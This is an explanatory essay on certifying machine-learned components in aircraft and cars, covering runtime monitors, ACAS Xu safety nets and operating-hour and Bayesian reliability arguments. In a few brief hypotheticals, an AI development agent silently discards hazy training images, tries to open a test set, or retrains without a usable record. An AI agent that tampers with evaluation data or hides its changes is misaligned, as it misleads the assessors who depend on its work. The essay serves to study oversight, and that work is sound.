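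ASTM adds an input manager to the monitor, switch and fallback. The input manager checks data before the monitor uses it. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares measurements with one another. For instance, if the measured distance to an obstacle suddenly grows while the car is driving towards it, that distance can't be right. The fallback may use only data that has passed these checks or comes from a source that is already trusted. This rule guards against the faulty distance estimate in the braking example, although a steady error of 20% could look consistent from one moment to the next.

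The designer also has to work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one fallback can deal with it. The aircraft may use the arrangement only within that coverage. For a runway detector, the fallback might be to climb away and try the landing again. Coverage would end once the aircraft can no longer do that safely, even if the monitor still works.

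The FAA has taken an interest in the standard, which is different from accepting it as a way to comply with the agency's rules. An FAA employee wrote with Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues about the thinking behind the standard's revision. The US government's June 2026 final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, assessed runtime assurance among other ways to reduce risk.

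EASA's 2024 guidance treats the reduction of remaining safety risk as one of four building blocks, alongside trustworthiness analysis, human factors, and AI assurance, which contains the learning-assurance objectives. This structure suggests that EASA would accept a monitor as an addition to learning assurance rather than a replacement for it. Hobbs and colleagues similarly say that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

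### How reliable the monitor has to be

Suppose a network produces a dangerous output once in every 1,000 hours, and each one causes a catastrophe unless the monitor catches it. A monitor that catches 99% reduces the rate to one catastrophe in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Meeting it requires a monitor that misses no more than one dangerous output in a million and a fallback that works every time.

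The table shows how quickly the benefit disappears under less favourable assumptions. The fourth and fifth rows keep the monitor that misses one in a million but assume the fallback can fail. In the last row, the fallback never fails, but the monitor achieves that miss rate only outside haze.

| Assumption | Catastrophes per hour |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 10⁻³ |
| Monitor misses 1% of dangerous outputs | 10⁻⁵ |
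| Monitor misses one in a million, and the fallback never fails | 10⁻⁹ |
| The fallback fails once in 10,000 uses | about 10⁻⁷ |
| The fallback fails once in 10,000 uses, and there is a false alarm every ten hours | about 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% of dangerous outputs occur in haze, where the monitor misses half | about 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

An applicant would struggle to show by testing that a monitor misses only one dangerous output in a million. For 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch about three million dangerous outputs in a row, compared with about 300 to support a claim that it catches 99%. At one dangerous output per 1,000 hours, three million would take three billion hours of operation. Engineers would have to create the errors artificially, and the result would apply only if the artificial errors were like the ones the network makes. A monitor based on physics has an advantage because engineers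 can prove its stopping-distance formula instead of testing it on samples, but they would still have to show how often the sensors and brakes fail.

The calculation also relies on the rate of one dangerous output per 1,000 hours, which comes from testing the network. If the real rate were one per hour, the monitor could miss only one dangerous output in a billion. A worse network therefore requires a more reliable monitor, which supports ASTM's advice not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

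#### Failures with the same cause

When a monitor tends to fail in the same conditions as the network, as in the haze row of the table, its low miss rate in clear weather matters very little. The assessor needs to know how often the monitor misses an error *given that* the network has made one, and she can't learn that from a test on ordinary flights.

An AI agent could easily make the runway detector and its neural-network monitor prone to the same failures by training both on the same cleaned images. Even a monitor from another supplier could fail in haze along with the detector if both used the same camera, because separate development teams can't recover information missing from the image.

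A monitor for the runway detector could instead compare the detector's output with the aircraft's satellite position and a map of the airport. If the nearest taxiway is 150 metres from the runway, a position accurate to within ten metres is enough to reject an approach to the taxiway. The same position can't reveal that the detector has placed the centre line four metres too far left. A monitor that could catch every such error would need a more accurate source of position than the detector, and the aircraft could then use that source to land. Runtime assurance works best when checking for danger requires much less precision than performing the task.

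### False alarms

A monitor that intervenes too readily can be dangerous. In the table, a false alarm every ten hours makes the system 100 times less safe, because each false alarm triggers a fallback that sometimes fails. Boeing's MCAS was an automatic safety function of this kind, and it activated repeatedly and unnecessarily on both 737 MAX flights that crashed.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm as their first requirement, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and so lose its protection.

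To decide when Auto GCAS should intervene, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at different angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The results led to a limit of 1.5 seconds before a pull-up would be too late. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an intervention after that point isn't a nuisance. Waiting this long leaves a small margin for error in the terrain map or the aircraft's position. Pilots can choose between a normal setting and one with smaller margins for flying low.

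### Detectors for unfamiliar images

When nobody has specified a physical limit, engineers can try to detect inputs that are unlike the training data. An out-of-distribution detector measures this difference and raises an alarm if it is too large. The detector doesn't check whether the model's answer is right.

This kind of monitor might not catch the agent's mistake with the haze images. The agent's script removed most of them, but the few that remained could make haze familiar to the monitor without training the detector to find runways in it. If the script had removed every hazy image, haze could have triggered the alarm. The crew would then lose the detector in haze, which is inconvenient but much better than following a wrong answer.

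A network's measure of what is unfamiliar can differ greatly from a person's judgement. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models, which learn how probable different images are, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models rated photographs of house numbers as *more* probable than photographs of the kind they had learned from, so an alarm for improbable images would have let the house numbers through. Researchers have since found ways to correct this particular error, but a detector that flags house numbers may still miss haze, so an assessor has to test it on haze.

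Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose that 50 in 10,000 approaches are hazy, and that the detector raises an alarm on 95% of those and on 5% of the clear ones. It would give about 48 correct alarms and 498 false ones. Crews who climbed away at every alarm would abandon more than ten clear approaches for each hazy one, and once they learned that most alarms were false, they might ignore a correct one.

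### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

Runtime assurance is much easier for a collision-avoidance system, because engineers can know in advance exactly where the network is wrong. The table that the ACAS Xu networks imitate needs about 4 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. The networks are smaller but don't always reproduce the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that the networks gave the table's advice in only about 57% to 70% of the situations that call for an avoidance manoeuvre. Their average accuracy over all situations can still look good, since the right advice is usually to do nothing.

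Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, keep the network and add back the parts of the table that the network gets wrong. They divide the possible encounters into small boxes, using the values in the table as corners. A network passes in a box if the only advice it can give there is advice the table gives at one of the corners. A fast verification program checks all the boxes first, and slower, exact programs check those it can't decide. The fast program took about 15 minutes for each of three sets of networks, and the exact ones took between 48 and 63 hours.

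The aircraft carries the network, a list of the boxes that failed, and the table's entries for those boxes, which the researchers call the safety net. Each time the system needs advice, a small monitoring program looks up which box the encounter is in. It uses the table if the box is on the list and the network otherwise. Engineers worked out before the flight where the network could be wrong, so the monitor doesn't have to detect its errors during the flight.

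This design makes some of the usual process evidence unnecessary. The researchers trained and evaluated the networks on the whole table, which would be a serious fault in a runway detector. These networks have no new cases to generalise to, so the researchers could train them to memorise the table.

Damour and colleagues limited the proof to 304,000 boxes by fixing the speeds of both aircraft and considering only encounters with no time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. They argued that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, but this argument is weaker than a proof for all speeds.

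In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler check on open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They compared the networks with the tables at every grid point, about 2 million for the horizontal system and 36 million for the vertical one. The networks were right at 99.65% and 97.77% of the points on average. With table entries stored for the points the networks got wrong, the two systems took up about 5 MB and 234 MB. The check does not cover values between the grid points, and the full ACAS Xu would need a grid of around 1.2 billion points for each part of the system.

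Christensen and colleagues point out that even a poor network can be made safe in this way, though it needs a larger table. An agent's bad choices during development would therefore increase memory use without making the advice wrong at the points checked. This design comes about as close as any existing one to making it irrelevant how a network was developed, but it is possible only because a complete table of correct answers already existed, and the runway detector has no such table.

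### The process evidence that remains

Runtime assurance moves the need for process evidence from the network to smaller components. ASTM requires designers to develop the monitor, switch, fallback and input manager to the level of assurance set by the safety assessment. If a failure of the runtime assurance system would be catastrophic, designers must produce the process evidence for these components that is normally required for Level A software.

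This is a good exchange for an applicant with an agent-built model. The braking monitor might take a few hundred lines of ordinary code. An engineer can trace each line to the stopping-distance formula, and a reviewer can question her about the assumed deceleration. A team could also prove that the code implements the formula correctly. Even if an agent also wrote the monitor, a person could read all of it, which nobody can do with 10,000 training experiments.

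A monitor that is itself a trained model helps the applicant less, because the applicant then has to explain where a second set of images came from and show that its gaps differ from those in the first. In the ACAS Xu design, the evidence has to be about the lookup table instead, so an assessor has to trust the engineers who calculated the table and the process by which authorities approved it.

Damour and colleagues also kept process evidence about the network. Their certification argument, which has about 120 parts, aims to show both that the system meets its requirements and that the developers worked with enough discipline to make errors unlikely. Even when the safety net corrects every known disagreement, evidence of that discipline gives some protection if the verification program has a bug or the check covers less than its designers believed. A follow-up, *Toward the certification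 of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022), fits the argument to the industry standard in preparation.

### No safe fallback, or no boundary to monitor

A car can stop and a reactor can shut down, though the reactor still needs cooling. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, but it can often circle while the crew decides what to do. Sometimes there is no such safe fallback. An insulin pump that switches itself off protects the patient from an overdose, but a patient who makes no insulin may be in danger within hours. An aircraft short of fuel may not be able to abandon its approach, in which case a correct alarm from the monitor doesn't help the crew much.

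A monitor also needs a measurable quantity with a clear limit, such as distance to an obstacle or height above the ground. No sensor reading crosses a limit when a network overlooks a tumour in a scan, or when a language model gives a pilot plausible but bad advice. A monitor on the development agent itself would have the same problem. A simple program can detect and block an attempt to open the test set, but it has no such signal when the agent throws away images that matter.

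## Failure-free operation, and what a development record is worth in the calculation

An airline could fit the runway detector to its aircraft, leave the output disconnected, and compare that output with the surveyed runway positions. Every approach would test the detector in real conditions, including ones nobody had thought to list. If it failed in haze, the airline would probably find out in the first hazy week, even though nobody had read the script that removed the hazy images. Operating experience depends less on foresight than tests, proofs or monitors do, but it takes a long time to collect.

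### How many hours a target requires

Suppose a component fails at random, at a constant rate of *p* per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *p*, an assessor needs a run so long that a component with a rate of exactly *p* would survive it only 5% of the time:

e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3/*p*

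A component with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to complete the run without failing. If the component fails once during the run, the required length rises to about 4.7/*p*. As with a held-out test, the required length does not depend on who developed the component. The table applies the rule to aviation's targets.

| Severity | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running continuously | 100 units running continuously |
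|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

At 3,000 hours a year each, 100 airliners would fly 300,000 hours in a year. The same fleet would fly only about 10 million hours in its whole life, too few to confirm the targets in the last two rows. The draft ARP6983/ED-324 limits machine learning to DAL C, which corresponds to the Major row. The committee gave a different reason for that limit, but the limit means that a fleet could check the target rate for any machine learning the document's first issue allows.

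### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined several ways to avoid such long tests. The simplest is to test many copies at once. But if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before the first failure. Butler and Finelli thought a test programme could rarely afford more than ten copies.

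Another approach is to extrapolate from a trend. Each time a program fails, its developers remove the bug, and a statistical model predicts how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One of them failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. A development agent that retrained the runway detector after every failure would face the same problem, because making each fix faster wouldn't make the next failure appear sooner.

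Testers can also run a program faster than it will run in service. A system that needs only one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years at a tenth of a second per input. But a flight-control program already reads about ten inputs a second, so there is little time to save. Somebody also has to decide whether each output is right, and this often takes longer than producing the output. Computers have become much faster since then, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that large simulations create new doubts about the simulator and the program that judges the outputs.

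Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) by considering what an assessor should believe after a successful test. If she begins with no opinion about the failure rate, then after *t* hours without a failure she should expect only an even chance of another *t* hours without one. If she wants a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand, she essentially has to believe the system meets that target before she starts testing.

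Some people have used this argument to defend the aviation standard, saying that nobody can reasonably ask for an impossible demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, and think engineers should respond by collecting better evidence about which methods work. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can pay for.

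### Proven in use

Several safety standards let a developer count past service as evidence, usually under the name "proven in use". They include IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general, EN 50129 for railway signalling and ISO 26262 for cars. The developer must show that the item ran for long enough without a dangerous failure, that nobody made a significant change to it, that the new conditions resemble the old ones, and that someone would have noticed and reported a failure.

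For its most critical grade, ISO 26262 sets a target of 10⁻⁹ incidents per hour at 70% confidence, which by the same arithmetic takes about 1.2 billion hours without an incident. At 95% confidence, it would take about 3 billion. Four million cars driven 300 hours a year would accumulate 1.2 billion hours in one year, so a carmaker can sometimes use operating hours to show that it meets its target, which an aircraft maker can't do.

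A proven-in-use argument requires hours of service instead of a development record, which makes it attractive for a model whose development nobody understood. But the model still needs some other justification before it enters service. A retrained model also counts as a new item and starts with no hours, and companies whose agents can retrain every week will be tempted to do so.

### A target that operation can check

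Aviation's rates apply to functions of the aircraft, so engineers have to work out what they imply for a single network. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. He notes that aviation's software guidelines intentionally avoid failure probabilities, but expects regulators to require them for machine learning in addition to a DAL. His derivation has four steps:

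1. Losing the warning would have only minor effects, so the target is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. Engineers divide this allowance among the parts that could cause the failure. The machine-learning component may miss a sign in no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.
3. The component examines 12 images and reports a sign if the network detects one in at least six of them.
4. If misses in different images are independent, the network can miss up to 12.4% of images and still meet the target. Pai sets the requirement at 10%.

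An ordinary image network could meet that requirement. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images would be enough to test it. A trial in operation could also test the complete component. By the 3/*p* rule, 15,000 taxi operations without a missed sign would confirm the target at 95% confidence, and 100 aircraft making five flights a day would complete them in a month. The pilot is still responsible for seeing the sign, so a failure during the trial would do little harm.

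The trial would also test the assumption in the fourth step. Suppose 0.5% of taxi operations take place in haze, where the network misses every sign. The component would then fail in at least 0.5% of operations, which is 25 times the target. The network could still miss fewer than 10% of images overall and pass a test of single images, but in 15,000 taxi operations it would miss about 75 signs.

### Adding the development record

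The 3/*p* rule doesn't include what the assessor knew before the test. A good development record should presumably increase the assessor's confidence, but it isn't obvious how to combine a data-handling log with a number of flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both kinds of evidence and leaves how much weight to give each to judgement. Conservative Bayesian inference combines them in one formula.

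Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions achieves a given failure rate. Reviews and traceability are meant to leave no faults at all, and for simple products they sometimes succeed. Process evidence can therefore support a probability, *q*, that the product is fault-free, meaning it contains nothing that could cause the failure in question.

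The assessor doesn't know how often the product would fail if it did have a fault, so she assumes the worst. The worst case is not a product that fails constantly, because a short test would expose it. It is a product with a failure probability just above *p*, which is bad enough to make the claim false but good enough to survive a long test. A fault-free product survives *n* demands (occasions on which it has to work, such as landings) for certain, while this faulty one survives them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, her confidence that the failure probability is at most *p* is at least

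*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version, in which *q* is the probability that the product's failure rate is no higher than some very low level. Setting that level to zero gives the formula above.

The general version is the right one for learned models. A trained network always gets some inputs wrong, so the probability that it is fault-free is zero. But engineers may have good reason to think that it fails no more than a tenth as often as the claim allows. If *q* is the probability of that, her confidence is at least

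*q*(1 − *p*/10)ⁿ / (*q*(1 − *p*/10)ⁿ + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

A good model now has a small chance of failing during the test, so passing the test is slightly weaker evidence. The number of demands required rises by about a ninth (a factor of 1/0.9). The table shows how many failure-free demands give 99% confidence.

| *q* | Product that may be fault-free | Learned model that may fail at most *p*/10 |
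|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4/*p* | 2.7/*p* |
| 0.5 | 4.6/*p* | 5.1/*p* |
| 0.1 | 6.8/*p* | 7.5/*p* |
| 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The table shows how many hours of failure-free operation the development record can save. For a learned model with a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour, evidence that raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.9 saves about 490,000 hours, or nearly seven months for 100 units running continuously. An applicant with an agent-built model and no usable record could make up the difference by running the units without failure for those extra months. For a target of 10⁻⁹, the same evidence would save 4.9 billion hours and still leave 2.7 billion to complete.

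Reducing *q* from a small value to zero matters far more than reducing it from a large value to a small one. At *q* = 0.01, a product that may be fault-free needs 9.2/*p* of failure-free operation, less than four times as much as at *q* = 0.9. At *q* = 0, the assessor has to allow for a prior under which the failure probability is certain to be just above *p*, and no test can rule that out. An applicant without a record therefore needs some other reason, though not necessarily a strong one, to believe that the model could be good enough.

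An assessor with no opinion could instead treat every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She would then need only about 3/*p* demands for 95% confidence, as in the ordinary rule, but she would begin almost certain that the product fails very often. A short successful test rules out such bad products, and she quickly becomes confident because she gave little weight to failure probabilities only slightly above *p*. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that an assumption that looks pessimistic before a test can produce optimistic conclusions after it.

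### What this implies for DO-178C

The same reasoning gives the best available account of why aviation's approach to ordinary software might work. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose that the objectives of DO-178C give certifiers confidence that software has no serious faults. The probability that the software survives *n* flights is then

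*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

where *f* is the chance that it fails on a flight if it does have a fault. However large *n* becomes, the result never falls below *q*. If certifiers could justify a *q* of 0.99, they would have 99% confidence in the software for the life of the aircraft type, without having to test it for billions of hours.

Certifiers also want protection in case the software does have a fault, but about 1,000 test flights can't provide much for an aircraft type that may make 100 million flights. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million by 2014. Rushby and colleagues argue that, to begin with, certifiers need only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those flights are free of failures, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

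Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case figures show how much the development record contributes. After a fleet has run for a year without failing, an assessor with a *q* of 0.5 can be more than 80% sure that it will run a second year without failing, and one with a *q* of 0.9 can be more than 95% sure. Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who began with no opinion, could be only 50% sure.

Nobody had measured *q* for any level of DO-178C when Rushby and colleagues wrote. They proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems meeting a given group of objectives would ever fail from the kind of error those objectives guard against.

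For a learned model, the result is not guaranteed to stay at or above *q*. Even a very good model that fails on one flight in a million would be expected to fail 62 times in 62 million flights. Process evidence can make it more likely that the model is good enough, but it can't support a claim that the model will never fail. The argument that may justify DO-178C is therefore unavailable for a learned component whose failure could be catastrophic, even with a perfect record.

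### Where *q* could come from without a record

Good scores on a sealed test are the same kind of evidence as failure-free demands, not a separate source of *q*. An assessor can add them to *n* if the test cases represent real operation, but she shouldn't count them twice.

A proof can supply *q* when engineers can write down what the model must not do, as with collision avoidance. *q* is then the probability that the verifier is right and the proved properties rule out every dangerous failure. *q* is less than 1, given that eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition made at least one error. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, and without such figures an assessor has to guess.

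Architecture is the more widely useful source. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *q* for a self-driving car on its safety subsystem, which might only have to bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify this subsystem by conventional methods. If it prevents every accident of the kind in question, the assessor can apply their confidence in it to the whole car, whatever an agent did while training the network. But when setting *q*, the assessor has to allow for conditions in which the network and the safety subsystem fail together.

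#### Earlier models from the same pipeline

A company might also argue that its agent has produced good models before. Strigini and Povyakalo accept a version of this argument, in which the same organisation and process have already produced a series of similar products that proved to be fault-free. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if an assessor starts with no opinion about a method, and the method then succeeds in all *n* attempts, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes give a *q* of 0.9, and a *q* of 0.99 requires 98.

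Establishing each success takes many hours of operation. For a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a successful model fails no more than once in a million hours, and showing this takes 3 million failure-free hours by the 3/*p* rule. Eight such models need 24 million hours, while the resulting *q* of 0.9 reduces the hours needed for the ninth by about half a million. The argument is therefore worth making only if the earlier models accumulated their hours in ordinary service.

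The value of a development record also depends on the new model belonging to the same population as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, and found no accepted way to measure the similarity. A company can keep an AI agent more constant than a human team, whose members come and go, by running the same version with the same instructions and data sources. The assessor would need a record of those versions, instructions and sources, which a simple program could check, and a list of every model the pipeline had released, including any that the company withdrew.

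The inference fails if the AI company has replaced the agent's underlying model, or if the new product has a different camera or job. It can also fail when all of these stay the same. Suppose the agent's script removed the hazy images for all eight earlier detectors, and the airlines that bought them fly in dry regions. All eight would have excellent records. The ninth detector, sold to an airline in a hazy region, would have the same flaw despite a *q* of 0.9.

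### Driverless cars and the assumptions behind the count

Driverless cars are the largest current trial of this kind of evidence. Waymo reported that its cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025. Zhao and colleagues want 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe as human drivers in the United States were in 2013, when there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

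| Method | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 3/*p* rule, as used in a RAND Corporation study | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian inference, *q* = 0.9 | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian inference, *q* = 0.1 | 476 million |

Here *q* is the probability, before any road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. If Waymo's 127 million miles met all the assumptions, they would be almost twice what an assessor needs at a *q* of 0.9 and about a quarter of what she needs at 0.1. The mileage would then be enough only if somebody could defend the higher figure.

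However, the method depends on the demanding assumption that every mile is an independent trial of an unchanging car in unchanging conditions. Waymo has updated its software and expanded to new cities while collecting its miles. To account for an update, Zhao and colleagues ask how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the new version needs no more miles if she is certain, about 19 million if she is 99% sure, and about 170 million if she is 80% sure.

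The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the old version had strong evidence from before road testing, whereas the new one has only an 80% chance of being no worse than the old one. An agent that retrains a model without leaving a usable account of what it changed could put an assessor in that position.

The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a car has completed 200 scenarios without a failure in its new conditions. Adding 1,000 scenarios from the old conditions raises confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, and adding more barely helps because doubts about the move remain.

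Trials that resemble one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that her tests are correlated. Further successes can't undermine her confidence if the system may be fault-free, but if it can't be, a long enough run of them eventually will, because it looks increasingly likely that the tests were all alike. A learned model can't be assumed to have any chance of being fault-free, so a perfect record from one airport in good weather should make her suspicious.

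A death also has a much larger effect than the ordinary rule suggests. For a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, one death raises the required mileage at a *q* of 0.9 from about 190 million miles to 3.9 billion. Under the ordinary rule, one death raises it only from about 730 million miles to 1.15 billion. The effect is larger because the assessor began by believing that the car was probably extremely safe, and a death is hard to reconcile with that belief.

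It is not always clear which crashes to count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. An assessor judging the Waymo's driving could reasonably leave this crash out, but she has to set the rule for excluding crashes before she sees the results.

Because early claims about safety may be wrong, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue that developers should limit how much their cars drive at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this as staged deployment, in which each period of safe driving supports a prediction for a limited period ahead. Rushby and colleagues think aircraft software gains trust in this way, and the method would suit an agent-built model. But it works only if the developer notices every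 failure.

Salako and Muhammad show how difficult that can be for a car's safety monitor. If the monitor brakes and there is no crash, an analyst has to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger, and some logs record a failure but not its type. They found that even an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

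The airline that tests the runway detector with its output disconnected avoids this problem because it checks every answer against a surveyed position. That comparison may stop once the detector is in service. If the detector then misses a runway in haze, but the pilot sees it and lands normally, nobody has a reason to file a report, and the flight counts as another failure-free flight.
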